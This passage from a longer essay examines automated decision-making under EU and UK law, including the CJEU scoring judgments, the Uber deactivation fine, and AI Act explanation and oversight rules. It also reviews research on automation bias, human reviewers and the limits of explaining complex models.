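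This makes it much less useful to put an employee at the end of the process. Suppose a bank clerk looks at every application but refuses nearly everyone with a low score. The bank may be able to argue that a person made the decision, but the scoring company cannot, because no person was involved in producing the score. The applicant can then demand an explanation and human intervention from the scoring company. That intervention may have limited value, since an employee there can correct the score but cannot grant the loan.

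The court did not specify how strongly a decision must draw on a score to meet its test. It relied on the finding that low scores led to refusals in almost all cases, and most other uses of scores are less clear-cut. A landlord might treat a credit score as one of five considerations, and a benefits office might investigate half of the people its software flags. The share of cases in which staff depart from the score would be important evidence in such disputes, but only the deployer has that information.

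The CJEU also did not decide whether SCHUFA's business was lawful. Since scoring of this kind falls under the prohibition, SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The only possible legal basis the Wiesbaden court had identified was a paragraph of the German data protection act that regulates the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether that paragraph is sufficient, but set out the conditions. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, and it cannot authorise profiling that disregards the GDPR's general principles or lacks an ordinary legal ground.

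### The procedure and principles actually applied

In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her as too great a risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court and argued that it did not have to tell her any more because of a trade secret.

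According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had given CK a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the agency provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already met its obligation. CK took the city to the Vienna administrative court.

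That court appointed an expert to determine what the agency should disclose. At a minimum, the expert said, this included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the explanation. The score the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the agency had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna judges suspected that the information it had sent her was false.

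The CJEU first compared the language versions of the GDPR. Some emphasise that the information must be useful or relevant, and others that it must be important, while the German and English words can also mean intelligible. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered the purpose of the right, which for automated decisions is mainly to let people state their point of view and contest the decision. People cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The expert group had given almost the same justification for explicability in 2019. The court also cited recital 71 and concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result in the person's case.

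Selbst and Powles were therefore right about the outcome. The court found the right in Article 15, so its omission from Article 22 did not matter.

A controller must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement. The CJEU suggested that, for profiling like the agency's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU did not say which counterfactual a controller should choose when several are true, so a bank could still pick the one that is hardest to dispute.

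The judgment is stricter than the guidelines in one important respect. The expert group asked for decisions to be explainable "to the extent possible", whereas the CJEU held that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a controller of its duty to explain them. A company is therefore unlikely to satisfy an Austrian or German court by saying that its neural network is too complex to explain. However, the agency's scoring seems to have been simple enough for an expert to list its factors, so the CJEU did not have to consider a model that nobody can explain.

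The phrase "actually applied" also matters for post-hoc explanations. It requires an account of the process that produced the result, and a separate method may produce a plausible account of a different process. In CK's case, the explanation "equal weighting" was concise and easy to understand, but it did not fit the rating she received. The CJEU held that the agency had to explain the difference between the score it had sent her and the actual profile.

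The judgment did not, however, adopt the expert's list as a minimum. People have a separate right under Article 15 to see their own data, so they can find a wrong entry. But to check whether the controller used the data as it claims, they would need more than a concise explanation, such as the formula or the list of other people's scores. The judgment leaves it to an authority or a court to obtain such material if the controller objects to disclosing it.

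### Trade secrets

Both SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The GDPR gives them some support. Under one of its recitals, access to data should not adversely affect trade secrets or intellectual property, but this should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". An Austrian provision went further and excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

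The CJEU held that EU law rules out such a provision, because a member state cannot decide the result of weighing the interests in advance. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much of the material the person may see.

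The Houston judge handled the same conflict differently, because he thought the software company could keep its secrets but the school district should give up a policy that depended on them. The European procedure lets the deployer keep using the system and has a neutral party review the secret material. This is a reasonable compromise for a dispute over a formula. An authority with the full formula could have checked within days whether the agency had weighted CK's data equally. But CK would have to trust the authority's check, and she cannot point out a mistake in a passage she is not allowed to read.

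The process is also slow. CK had a final ruling in her favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU was still explaining what the agency had to give her. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract. The judgment should shorten later cases because controllers can no longer refuse outright, though they can still force a customer to go to an authority.

National authorities and courts have begun to apply the two judgments. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article in a trade publication, reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority declared certain automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. Two months later a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. In August 2026 a court in Berlin upheld an order against a solar company that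 ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. The details of a sufficient explanation are still unsettled. In April 2026 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on a draft that covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and how far trade secrets can limit them. A few days earlier it had published a survey of Dutch residents, almost 40% of whom were unaware that they could ask for a person to intervene.

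### The fine against Uber

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions concerns Uber drivers who lost access to the app they earned their living through. CNIL, the French data protection authority, traces the case to 2020 in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026). That year, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint in France on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. The drivers objected to how Uber informed them, to its transfers of their data outside the EU, and to the automatic blocking of their accounts.

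Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so under the GDPR the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation and the French authority cooperated. The complaint resulted in three fines. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for the transfers. It decided on the third fine, for the blocked accounts, on 17 August 2026, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, and made the decision public four days later.

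The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarizes the Dutch data protection authority's findings for 2018 to 2022. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings fell too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while blocked. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and violated the prohibition in Article 22. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped both violations.

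The CNIL adds that the deactivations counted as automated because of a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", and that the loss of income made their effect significant. Monique Verdier, the deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said in a statement that PPC Land reproduces, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

Uber disputes the facts and the amount of the fine. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), the company argues that most suspensions are brief, that a person is always involved before a permanent deactivation, and that drivers can appeal. It ended the practices years ago. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and notes that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

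The claim about permanent deactivations is the most important of these objections. If Uber can prove that someone with the power to overrule the system really examined each case, Article 22 would not apply to those decisions. The courts will have to look at what the employees did and whether they ever kept a driver the system had marked for removal. But this proof would not help Uber with the temporary blocks, and a driver who cannot work for a week after being wrongly suspected of fraud may be unable to pay the rent.

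The possibility of an appeal is a weaker defence. Article 22 requires an appeal as a safeguard when an automated decision falls under an exception, but offering one doesn't create an exception. A right to contest would also have been of limited use to drivers who did not know that software had blocked them. They would have argued that a manager had misjudged them, when the useful argument might have been that three customers had given low ratings because of a traffic jam.

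The count of 126 drivers covers one year and one ground for deactivation, so it does not include suspensions for suspected fraud. PPC Land notes that the authority has not published a total. The number of drivers affected is relevant to the size of the fine but not to whether Uber broke the law, since a single unlawful decision would be a violation.

The legal maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the authority could have fined it about €1.78 billion and chose a little less than half of that. Sterling ranks the fine as the second largest under the GDPR, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023. Uber has appealed, and the EDPB stresses that there is no final judicial decision yet. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled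 by courts or were still being contested.

Whatever the courts decide, the fine will not return lost income to the drivers. They could sue for compensation under a separate article of the GDPR, but the earliest deactivations had happened eight years before the authority made its decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR offers little protection when a human makes a decision with the help of software. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover such decisions. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that has based a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A benefits official who refuses an application after consulting a risk score would have to tell the applicant what the score contributed, even if the official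 also read the whole file.

The right under Article 86 applies only if the system serves one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, other than the management of critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person must also consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, a condition that is easy to meet because it depends on her own view. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right elsewhere, so an applicant whose loan is refused by a fully automated decision would have to rely on the GDPR.

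Article 86 entitles people only to an explanation, not to human intervention or a way to contest the decision. One could argue that these are unnecessary because a person has already made the decision, but that person may have followed the score without thinking. An applicant who learns this from the explanation will need another procedure, such as an administrative appeal or a discrimination claim, to get the decision changed.

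The duty to explain a decision falls on the deployer, which may depend on the provider for the information it needs. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to include information for explaining the output only "where applicable", so a benefits office that wants to explain its decisions should insist on that information before it buys the software.

It is not entirely clear when the right begins. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the main rules of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in the chapter on supervision and remedies, so one could argue that people already have the right. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk is in the postponed chapter. A deployer that received a request today could reply that it does not legally have a high-risk system yet.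 In practice, people will probably have to wait until 2 December 2027.

### Britain's reversal of the rule

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after it left the EU, but Parliament replaced that article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22 generally prohibited significant automated decisions. The new rules, in force since February 2026, allow them as long as the organisation provides safeguards. It must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

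The old restriction still applies to sensitive data. An insurer that processes medicine claims in Britain would still need explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law combined with a substantial public interest. A bank that scores loan applications on income and debts no longer needs any of the three exceptions, but it still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data.

The British act is clearer than the GDPR about nominal reviewers. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and it requires considering how far the decision was based on profiling. An employee who approves every refusal unread would presumably fail this test. Ministers may define meaningful involvement further by regulation.

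| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | UK rules since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role in the decision | None, or only a token one | Any | No meaningful involvement |
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Permitted | Permitted, except with sensitive data |
| What the person learns | Procedure and principles actually applied, on request under Article 15 | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Information about the decision |
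| Human intervention | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right to contest | Yes | No | Yes |

For someone who has already received a refusal, the European and British rights look much the same. The main difference is that the GDPR requires a company to have a reason for leaving people out of the decision, while the British rules require only a procedure for involving them afterwards. Under the new British rules, Uber could probably have blocked drivers lawfully by telling them about the system and offering a proper review. That would suit drivers who know how to complain and are able to wait. Other drivers would benefit more from a human check before the block than from a right to contest it.

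### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission wants to move some way in the same direction. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that includes a new version of Article 22. According to PPC Land, the new version would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make explicit that a controller may decide solely by automated means even if a human could have made the decision.

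The second change concerns the exception for contracts. At present, a customer refused by a bank can argue that an automated decision was not *necessary* for her contract, because the bank employs people who could have assessed her application. The proposal would remove that argument. Because a person could make nearly every decision that software makes, the exception would become much wider. People would then rely more on the safeguards, and less on the prohibition, for protection.

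EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal abandons a prohibition that has limited exceptions. Member state governments seem to have had doubts as well. The Council of the EU, which represents them, discussed a compromise text in February 2026. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), that text appears to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

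The legislators dealt with the AI Act separately because its deadlines were approaching. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the two halves of the package had diverged sharply and that negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on the AI half on 7 May. The postponement of the high-risk rules became law in July. The changes to the GDPR were still a proposal in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber under the existing Article 22.

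## What human reviewers do with explanations

A right to human intervention gives the woman with the refused claim a reviewer, but she still depends on how he treats the software's result. An explanation may help him notice that the software misread her receipt. It may also make a wrong refusal look well founded, so that he confirms it more confidently. Researchers have observed both effects, and the harmful one is common enough that it isn't safe to assume that an explanation improves a review.

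### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
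- interpret the output correctly, for example with the tools available for this
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

The article does not oblige anyone to use these abilities. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes, it requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, where a deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.)

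People can know about automation bias and still have it, so awareness is a weak safeguard. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors, not diagnoses, so the assistance may still have reduced the total number of mistakes. Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

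### Wrong advice with an explanation attached

According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), over-reliance usually means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, but it can also mean handing a decision to a system that should not make it. Researchers can test whether explanations reduce over-reliance by giving people some wrong advice, with and without an explanation, and comparing how often they accept it.

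Many early studies did not distinguish better judgement from more frequent agreement with the AI system. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and noted that the AI system alone would have done better. In one of them, people spotted deceptive reviews 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% of the time with an AI system that was right in 87.0% of cases. Participants in such an experiment can improve simply by agreeing with the system more often.

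Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. On the reviews, the system was right 84% of the time and the larger bonuses started above 90%, so nobody could earn them by copying it. Some participants saw the system's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the recommendation.

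On the beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time without help, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% with an explanation of the recommended answer added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, participants who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the system was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

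The logic questions show how this can happen. The researchers took explanations of the correct answers from a preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at a similar length. A participant who judged an argument by how well it read would have learned little about whether the answer was right.

Explanations can harm the people who ask for a review even if they don't lower reviewers' accuracy on average. Suppose that with an explanation, reviewers confirm 94% of correct decisions instead of 90%, but catch only 40% of wrong ones instead of 50%. If one decision in ten is wrong, their overall accuracy rises from 86% to 88.6%. But people with good grounds are more likely to complain, so wrong decisions can be more common among those under review. If half of those decisions are wrong, accuracy falls from 70% to 67%.

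*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On tasks that required a choice among fixed options, as most reviews of decisions do, the loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27).

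On average, explanations from the system made no significant difference. They may still matter in some cases, because results varied greatly between experiments and opposite effects can cancel out in an average. But a deployer that claims explanations will make its reviewers more accurate has no general evidence to cite.

The relative ability of people and AI mattered much more. When people were better than the system, working with it improved on both (*g* = 0.46). When the system was better, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own (*g* = −0.54). One team had used the same interface and the same pool of participants for two tasks in which the AI system was equally accurate:

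| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. A benefits official who has talked to the applicant may be like the people looking at birds. If he has only the data the software used, he is probably closer to the people reading hotel reviews.

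More recent studies have found similar problems. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgement is most needed. AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions that the model had answered correctly. The gain was only 5.3 points, and not statistically significant, on the 76 that the model had got wrong. The experiment tested showing people the model's output, which is not quite the same as explaining it.

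*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanation interfaces, including an assistant that people could question. Participants felt they understood the system better and trusted it more, and the researchers think this partly explains why they also over-relied on it more. Participants who scored higher on a test of how well they understood the role of the inputs also performed better. A deployer that evaluates explanations by asking staff whether they are helpful could therefore choose explanations that mislead staff.

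### Professionals and a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose between the two in each pair, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much borrowed money to return.

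About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told users which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, calculated with LIME, a feature attribution method. A user of the generic system could see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female".

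The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic system. The fair system did not remove the bias based on nationality.

The professionals often went against the advice. Even when one applicant had a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. People can evidently pick up a system's discrimination even when they ignore much of its advice.

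The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations, because everyone who had a system also saw its grades. It does show that making discrimination visible was not enough to stop it. The payment scheme may have contributed, since participants earned money for picking strong performers and nothing for being fair. Employers often reward staff in a similar way. In interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted more guidance on when to override a system, and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

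The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an American experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants saw five candidates, four of whom had equal credentials, and chose three to interview. Their choices followed the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations.

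### Poland's employment offices

Most of the evidence comes from experiments of this kind. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), empirical work on oversight focuses too narrowly on controlled studies, mostly of artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee systems at work.

From 2014 to 2019, every public employment office in Poland had to use software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. The software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from registration data, and a counsellor interviewed the person and chose the rest from fixed lists. Each answer was worth zero to eight points, and more points meant lower "employability". People with more than 22 points went into the second profile, and those with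 more than 59 went into the third. People in the third profile lost access to most training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs, which may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

The calculation was simple enough for anyone to follow. If someone with 55 points from the other questions told the counsellor that the office should find them work, the answer added seven points and moved them from the second profile to the third. But the ministry kept the scoring secret, and researchers could analyse it only after a leak and a lawsuit by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish campaign group.

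According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres said in a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. But the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, as the research institute HIIG notes, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the unemployed had no right of appeal. If counsellors rarely changed a profile under such rules, that would not show that they agreed with it. A counsellor who disagreed could also have entered a different answer in the interview, which the records would not have shown as a departure from the software.

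An override rate, the share of results that staff change, is hard to interpret even where staff are free to act. Suppose that two offices each review 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and that each reverses 50:

| | Wrong refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Office B | 5 | 45 | 140 |

Both offices have an override rate of 5%, but Office B would have made fewer mistakes without any review. To tell the two apart, a manager needs cases with a known correct answer, such as a few files with planted errors mixed in with the ordinary ones.

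### Reasons to agree with the software

Checking a result properly takes time. Suppose a bank allows an employee eight minutes to review each refusal, but reading a whole file takes 20. If one refusal in 20 is wrong, she will read for an average of 400 minutes to find one mistake. In that time she will finish 20 files, while the bank expects 50. If her manager counts only finished files, she will seem slow because she is careful.

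Reviewers who cannot keep up may delegate the review to AI. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a news report that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI to grade an OpenAI model's answers, which they had been hired to grade themselves. McClune blames the volume of work. When a reviewer pastes a file into a chatbot and accepts its opinion, a second AI system reviews the decision with hardly any human judgement involved.

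The risk of blame also encourages reviewers to agree with the software. If the employee approves a loan against its advice and the borrower defaults, her name is on the decision. If she confirms a wrong refusal, the bank will probably never find out, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay a loan. McClune argues that organisations penalise the person who overrides a system. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but a bank that investigates defaults and never its refusals creates that incentive, even if unintentionally.

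Explanations can persuade people without giving them anything to check. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that investigated suspected fraud and wrote a rationale when its conclusion differed from a classifier's result. The agent's rationales were coherent, but they led to misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement. The paper recommends studying people's reliance on a system's output separately from their reliance on its explanation.

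A benefits official might read that a claimant's spending is "inconsistent with the stated household size". This sounds like a reason, but he would not know which purchases to look at or how much a household of four ought to spend. If the explanation instead stated that the claim lists four children and the population register lists two, he could look at the register. (An explanation may also misrepresent what the model did, and the reviewer usually has no way to notice.)

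### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Book reviews were an exception to the main result of Bansal and colleagues' experiment. When the system was wrong about a book review, participants who saw an explanation of its recommendation did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. People working alone would have avoided most of the system's mistakes on these reviews. The researchers suggest that participants saw the system make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less, but caution that the tasks also differed in other ways.

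One idea is that an explanation helps when it makes the AI's answer easy to check. For example, anyone can follow a route drawn through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall, even if finding the route would have taken them ten minutes. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* cites a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues titled *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. Such cases may be uncommon. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 article whose title includes the claim that explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", meaning results better than either people or AI achieve alone.

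A useful explanation for the loan refusal in the earlier example could name the lender and the month of the missed payment, which the employee might check against that lender's records in one minute. If half of the wrong refusals come from incorrect payment records, one file in 40 contains such a mistake, and she needs 40 minutes to find one instead of 400. She will still miss the other half, including the applicant who was in hospital when the payment was due, unless she also looks beyond the facts in the explanation.

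Other remedies make people think about the evidence before they accept a result. In cognitive forcing, for instance, an interface might ask the reviewer for her own decision before it shows the software's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites one study that found less over-reliance with cognitive forcing and another that used partial explanations to try to reduce it. These methods work by slowing people down, which is a drawback for a busy office.

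Making reviewers more sceptical does not necessarily make them more accurate. Bansal and colleagues designed a version of their system that showed explanations for both its own answer and the alternative when its confidence was low. Participants agreed with the system's answer less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. After rejecting a wrong answer, they still had to find the right one, and the explanation may not have helped with that.

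### Green's case against relying on oversight

After surveying 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that if reviewers often miss errors, a law that requires a reviewer may do harm as well as too little good. He uses "oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score and release a defendant before trial.

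Green argues that these policies assume an ability that most research suggests people do not reliably have. The requirement therefore makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt without fixing its faults. An agency can answer criticism of a doubtful tool by pointing out that an official always makes the final decision. When the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that official, who may be a junior caseworker who had no part in choosing the tool.

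He would still let government agencies use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to review the justification and approve it democratically before the agency could use the algorithm. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would fail at this stage, no matter how many people were to supervise it.

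One reply is that oversight sometimes works. An article in The Parliament Magazine notes that child welfare experts in Britain corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Walter (2023) would use human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that particular case. This is close to Green's position, so the two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how much human oversight can be kept.

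Defenders of the AI Act could also point out that it does not rely on overseers alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the accompanying requirements, including risk management, data governance and accuracy. Article 14 is aimed in particular at the risks that remain after a provider has met these. This is a fair defence of the Act. Green's criticism applies better to Article 22 of the GDPR, where genuine human involvement exempts a decision from the prohibition even if the person is bad at spotting errors.

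Another reply is that human intervention after a complaint differs from the oversight that Green defines and most of the experiments tested, in which a person looks at a result as it appears. After a complaint, the decision subject can supply evidence that the software never had. The professor can read an accused student's drafts, and so does not have to outperform the detection software on the same essay. This is a good reason to expect more from intervention than from routine oversight, although few experiments have tested it directly, and such intervention helps only people who complain.

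The Polish case supports Green on the main point. Counsellors took part in every profiling interview for five years, but people in the third profile still lost access to help. The Supreme Audit Office found this exclusion discriminatory, which was one of the reasons the government withdrew the system in 2019.

### What a reviewer needs

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), detecting errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A better explanation can help with the first two but not the third. The evidence supports four more specific conditions, some more strongly than others.

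Giving reviewers independent information has the strongest support. People improved on AI systems mainly where they were already better at the task, and a reviewer who has only the same data as the software can seldom do better than it. Reviewers should get the decision subject's evidence and the original documents, and form a view of them before seeing the score. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study thought they contributed by assessing an applicant's particular situation. Reviewers can do this only if the deployer gives them information about that situation.

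A reviewer also needs the authority to change the outcome. The National Law Review, commenting on the Uber fine, says the reviewer should have enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation. In Poland and Idaho, staff who doubted a result often lacked that power. Formal authority may not be enough if people fear using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers' careers not suffer for overriding the system when their work is measured by throughput. It also recommends training with cases that the trainers know to be wrong, which would give staff practice in disagreeing.

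The case for giving reviewers enough time rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. An office can estimate how long a proper check takes and compare this with the number of files it expects each day. If a check takes 20 minutes and the schedule allows eight per file, the office has in effect decided that staff will confirm most results unread. It could instead review fewer cases properly, starting with those in which someone has objected or an error would have severe consequences.

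Recorded reasons have the least direct evidence behind them, but they address several of the problems above. Staff should record reasons when they agree with the software as well as when they override it, because agreeing becomes the easier choice if only overrides require a written paragraph. Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to review overrides too, since people may use their discretion to favour applicants like themselves. If several reviewers note in one month that the software misread receipts from the same pharmacy, the insurer can correct the fault for customers who never complained.

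## Technical limits on explaining a decision

The expert group asked for decisions to be explainable "to the extent possible". An engineer can nearly always produce some explanation of a model's output. It is harder to ensure the explanation's faithfulness, which is the degree to which it matches what produced the output. A complete account of a complex model's calculation is too long to use, but a shorter one may be unfaithful.

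### Why there is no short rule to report

The loan scorecard has three inputs with one weight each, so a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by 12 points. When inputs interact, the effect of a missed payment depends on the applicant's other inputs. It might lower the score by two points for someone with a steady job and by 30 for someone who has just moved house. With 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs that could interact and more than a million possible groups. A model won't use all of them, but ordinary training doesn't limit it to the few that a letter could mention.

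Suppose a bank's model consists of 1,000 decision trees, each of which checks four facts in the applicant's file and then adds or subtracts a few points. A complete explanation of one refusal would list the results of 4,000 checks and 1,000 point adjustments. The list would be correct, but no single line would be the reason for the refusal. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, people can follow at most about seven rules. The bank's engineers can therefore read every number in the model and still be unable to state its rule. Trade secrecy is a different problem, in which the company could state the rule but keeps it from outsiders.

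Some decisions by such a model are still easy to explain. An applicant with eight missed payments may be refused whatever else is in her file, and the bank can confirm this by changing the other facts and running the model again. Another applicant may fall just short because of dozens of small deductions. The bank may therefore be able to explain one refusal more fully than another.

### How a readable explanation can be wrong

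Suppose the bank summarises its 1,000 trees as "we refuse applicants with a missed payment", and this rule gives the same result as the model for 950 of 1,000 applicants. The rule is wrong for the other 50, and it can also give the wrong reason for an applicant whose result it matches. If she has a missed payment and heavy debts, the model may have refused her because of the debts and would have refused her even without the missed payment. A letter citing the rule would lead her to dispute a missed payment that made no difference.

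Researchers can measure part of this problem. LIME, the method that fits a simple linear model near the applicant's file, has a natural measure of error, which *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* writes as

$$LF(g,\hat p)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(z)-\hat p(z))^2\bigr]$$

Here *g* is the simple model, $\hat p$ is the bank's model, and *z* is an artificial file similar to the applicant's. A small value means that the two models give similar outputs on average in that neighbourhood. They may still differ on the applicant's own file, and they may compute similar outputs in different ways. A bank could nevertheless calculate this error for every explanation and withhold those for which it is large.

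### Two late payments

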